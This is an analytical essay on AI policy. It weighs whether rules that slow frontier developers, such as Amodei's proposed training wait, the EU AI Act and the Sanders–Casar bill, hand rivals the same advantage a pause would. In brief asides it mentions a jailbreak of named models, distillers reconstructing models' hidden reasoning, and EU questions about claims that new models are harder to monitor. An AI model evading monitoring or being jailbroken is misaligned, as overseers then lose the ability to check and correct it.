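If a rival's speed does not depend on the leader's, rules that make each of the leader's projects take a quarter longer reduce its lead over 15 months by as much as a three-month stop would, because the leader completes only 12 months' worth of work in that time. The objection that a stop is pointless because others would use the time to catch up therefore applies to the rules as well.

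Supporters of rules can reply that rules make developers use the time well, for example by testing a model or protecting it from theft. But a legislature could attach the same duties to a stop. Someone willing to give up three months of lead for careful testing also has no reason in principle to reject a three-month pause that achieves as much.

Hot Air raises the objection against Amodei's proposed law, which would bind only American companies. It notes that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, ranked just behind GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that in September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and leading Chinese research institutions published a five-stage road map towards self-improving AI. A single ranking is weaker evidence than Epoch's comparison across many benchmarks, but the road map suggests that some Chinese researchers want to do the work that Amodei's law would slow down.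 President Trump cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules in general, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that America's lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to hold China back. He thus accepts that rules cause delay and relies on the lead to absorb it. But the lead could also absorb a short pause, so his answer supports a surgical pause about as well as it supports his law.

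### Limits on training and automated research

The objection is strongest against rules meant to cause delay, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to help improve later ones. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The wait delays research less than a stop of the same length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20 per cent faster. During a 75-day wait, the developer does work that would have taken 62.5 days with the new model, so it loses 12.5 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the loss is 37.5 days. The rule therefore delays the developer most when AI speeds up research most, which is also when Amodei most wants to slow development and when a rival not bound by the rule gains most.

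These losses add up over successive models. The AI Futures Project estimated a total delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up at least half of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept to their own schedule. A shorter wait would use up less of the lead but also achieve less. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI already thinks that Amodei's rules would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams.

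Amodei's principle of blocking any model that passes a capability threshold without good enough safeguards could cause far longer delays. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that this principle and compulsory testing together come close to requiring a licence to train, which a government agency could refuse even without an imminent danger. If researchers needed two years to develop adequate safeguards, American developers would have to stay below the threshold for that long. Their rivals would then have the same chance to overtake them as under the pause that Amodei calls infeasible.

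### Disclosure laws and voluntary promises

The objection mostly doesn't apply to rules that take little time to follow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Hot Air. Staff have to write the plans and reports, but training can continue meanwhile.

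SB 315 in Illinois is also a transparency measure, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Compulsory audits would add little delay unless developers had to wait for the auditor's approval before they could continue training.

In June Anthropic proposed wider duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Hot Air cites a critic who objects to the same computing threshold in Anthropic's draft bill because today's frontier models use about 100 times as much computing. The June proposal's revenue and spending conditions would exempt most small developers.

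Less burdensome rules also spread more easily. New York followed California, and Parekh notes that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states kept making AI rules after Trump signed an order to curtail them, so a government that acts first may not be alone for long. But these laws do less than a limit on training, because a developer may still be free to build its next model after a published report shows that the current one is dangerous.

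The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company that broke its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, InfoCom reports. He therefore wants compulsory rules, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site.

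A company that keeps a voluntary promise while a rival breaks it has the same problem as a country that regulates alone. A national law solves this problem among American companies, even if it does nothing about Chinese ones. American developers are usually only a few months apart, so the rival a company fears most is often another American company, which the same law would bind.

### Access to the European market

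The European Union has few frontier developers of its own, but its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. These models are the versatile systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address the risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks and loss of control. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

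A company will accept a country's rules as a condition of selling there as long as they cost it less than it would lose by leaving. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of €2 billion in Europe and €10 billion elsewhere. It would accept a duty that costs €100 million a year, but it would leave Europe rather than obey a rule that cost it €3 billion a year by slowing its research everywhere. Market access is therefore a good way to impose tests and disclosure on foreign companies, but a poor way to make them train more slowly. It also has no effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing, and little on a Chinese developer whose open weights people can download from abroad.

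Most leading Western developers have chosen to cooperate with the EU. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but the act still applies to its models.

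The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

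By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Europe thus has a right to ask questions that many countries without a frontier developer lack, but it is less clear whether it can check the answers. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

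Other governments can use market access against Europe too. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on digital markets, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission may hesitate to use its strongest powers if it expects tariffs in return.

### The duties that Europe postponed

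The AI Act also regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as helping employers choose staff or banks decide who gets a loan. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

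Competitive pressure is a plausible reason for the delay, since European politicians and companies had complained that regulation was leaving them behind America and China. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so some delay might have been necessary even without foreign rivals. The same package adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

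The powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, even though these models are at the centre of the race. This may be because those rules fall mainly on American companies, whereas the high-risk duties would have burdened thousands of European ones. If so, the postponement of the high-risk duties suggests that governments are quickest to relax the rules that most burden their own companies. This supports the objection as a prediction of what governments will do, but it does not show that the high-risk duties would have made Europe fall behind.

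### Binding rules in China

China regulates AI too. Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, much as European law now requires. But the 2023 measures exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the public. A Chinese developer may therefore need the state's approval to launch a chatbot but not, under these measures, to train the underlying model.

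These rules are compatible with Beijing's refusal to slow down, because they control what AI tells Chinese citizens and delay developers mainly at release. China's rulers have evidently not concluded that every domestic rule will make China lose the AI race to America. Their guidance also covers the danger that Amodei's waiting period addresses. Hot Air notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement.

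Chinese officials have rejected limits on the pace of research, so Americans who say that China will not follow their rules are right about such limits. If they mean that Chinese companies work without any rules, they are wrong. The two countries could adopt similar duties on labelling, testing before release and incident reporting without much mutual trust, because each has its own reasons to want them.

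### Rules that protect a lead

Some rules help the country that adopts them even if no other country does. Suppose thieves have a 20 per cent chance each year of stealing enough from a developer to wipe out a seven-month lead. The expected loss is 1.4 months a year. A security rule that halves the chance of theft saves 0.7 of a month on average, so it is worth adopting even if it sets the developer back half a month.

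Rules against distillation may have a similar effect. ChinaTalk reports that, according to OpenAI, its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. A law would be more effective than one company's precautions, because distillers can turn to whichever developer protects its models least.

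Preventing accidents can also save time. OpenAI lost 11 days of training to a security failure in September. The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June also followed a security problem. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reports that Amazon told officials about a jailbreak affecting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the administration imposed export controls on both. The administration opposes slowing AI, yet it held back two leading American models without waiting for China to do the same. But it restricted access to finished models, not the research that could produce better ones.

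Amodei relies heavily on protecting America's lead to deal with China. He wants to combine domestic rules with chip controls, blocks on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and stronger protection for weights and research secrets. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as writing that this would give America "the best of both worlds". He has asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, which cover chips and chipmaking equipment. If domestic rules slowed American developers by 10 per cent and the controls slowed Chinese ones equally, the gap would stay the same. But the more America depends on these controls to offset the effects of its own caution, the harder it will be to offer to lift them in exchange for an agreement.

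### Two American proposals

Amodei has published an outline for a law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill with very different requirements.

| | Amodei's outline | The Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next, and a block on models too capable for their safeguards | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI until rules are ready |
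| Other duties | Risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators | Monitoring of frontier models and removal of dangerous capabilities |
| Who would decide | A qualified agency, with help from licensed evaluators | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Assumption about other countries | They may continue, but America can stay ahead | America can persuade or pressure them to stop |
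| Status in early December 2026 | No bill yet | Introduced in September |

Amodei's plan depends on the size of America's lead. If the lead fell to two months, the same waiting period could use it up. Legislators could let the agency adjust the wait as estimates of the lead changed, but developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how close China was. Parekh notes that Amodei intends his principles for states and other countries too, so he does not assume that America will always be alone in adopting them.

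No federal bill yet contains all five principles, so support for his plan is untested. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI has proposed writing such a bill and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Common Dreams quotes him as predicting that the company will keep opposing strong laws, and hoping that it will prove him wrong.

The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions only AI that exceeds human performance. A ban on AI that matches people would also cover the general-purpose AI that most leading companies are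 trying to build. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

American courts could not impose these penalties on a laboratory in Beijing. The bill would therefore commit the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls. Casar says the aim is for "no one, anywhere" to build AI too powerful for people to control. But in the summary, neither the ban nor the pause depends on what other countries do, so the United States would restrain itself first and then try to extend the restraint abroad.

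How far this would set America back depends on how long the new department took to write its rules. The EU's powers over general-purpose models began two years after the AI Act came into force. If the American pause also lasted two years and Chinese developers kept their present speed, they would take about seven months to pass the point where the Americans stopped, and would be ahead for the other 17. If the department finished in six months, America would be roughly level or slightly ahead. The permanent ban is harder to defend as a measure for one country, since it would eventually need other countries to join.

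In September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. To become law, it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

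European leaders hope that the election result will also make an international agreement easier. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, sees a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress, but expects this to take time.
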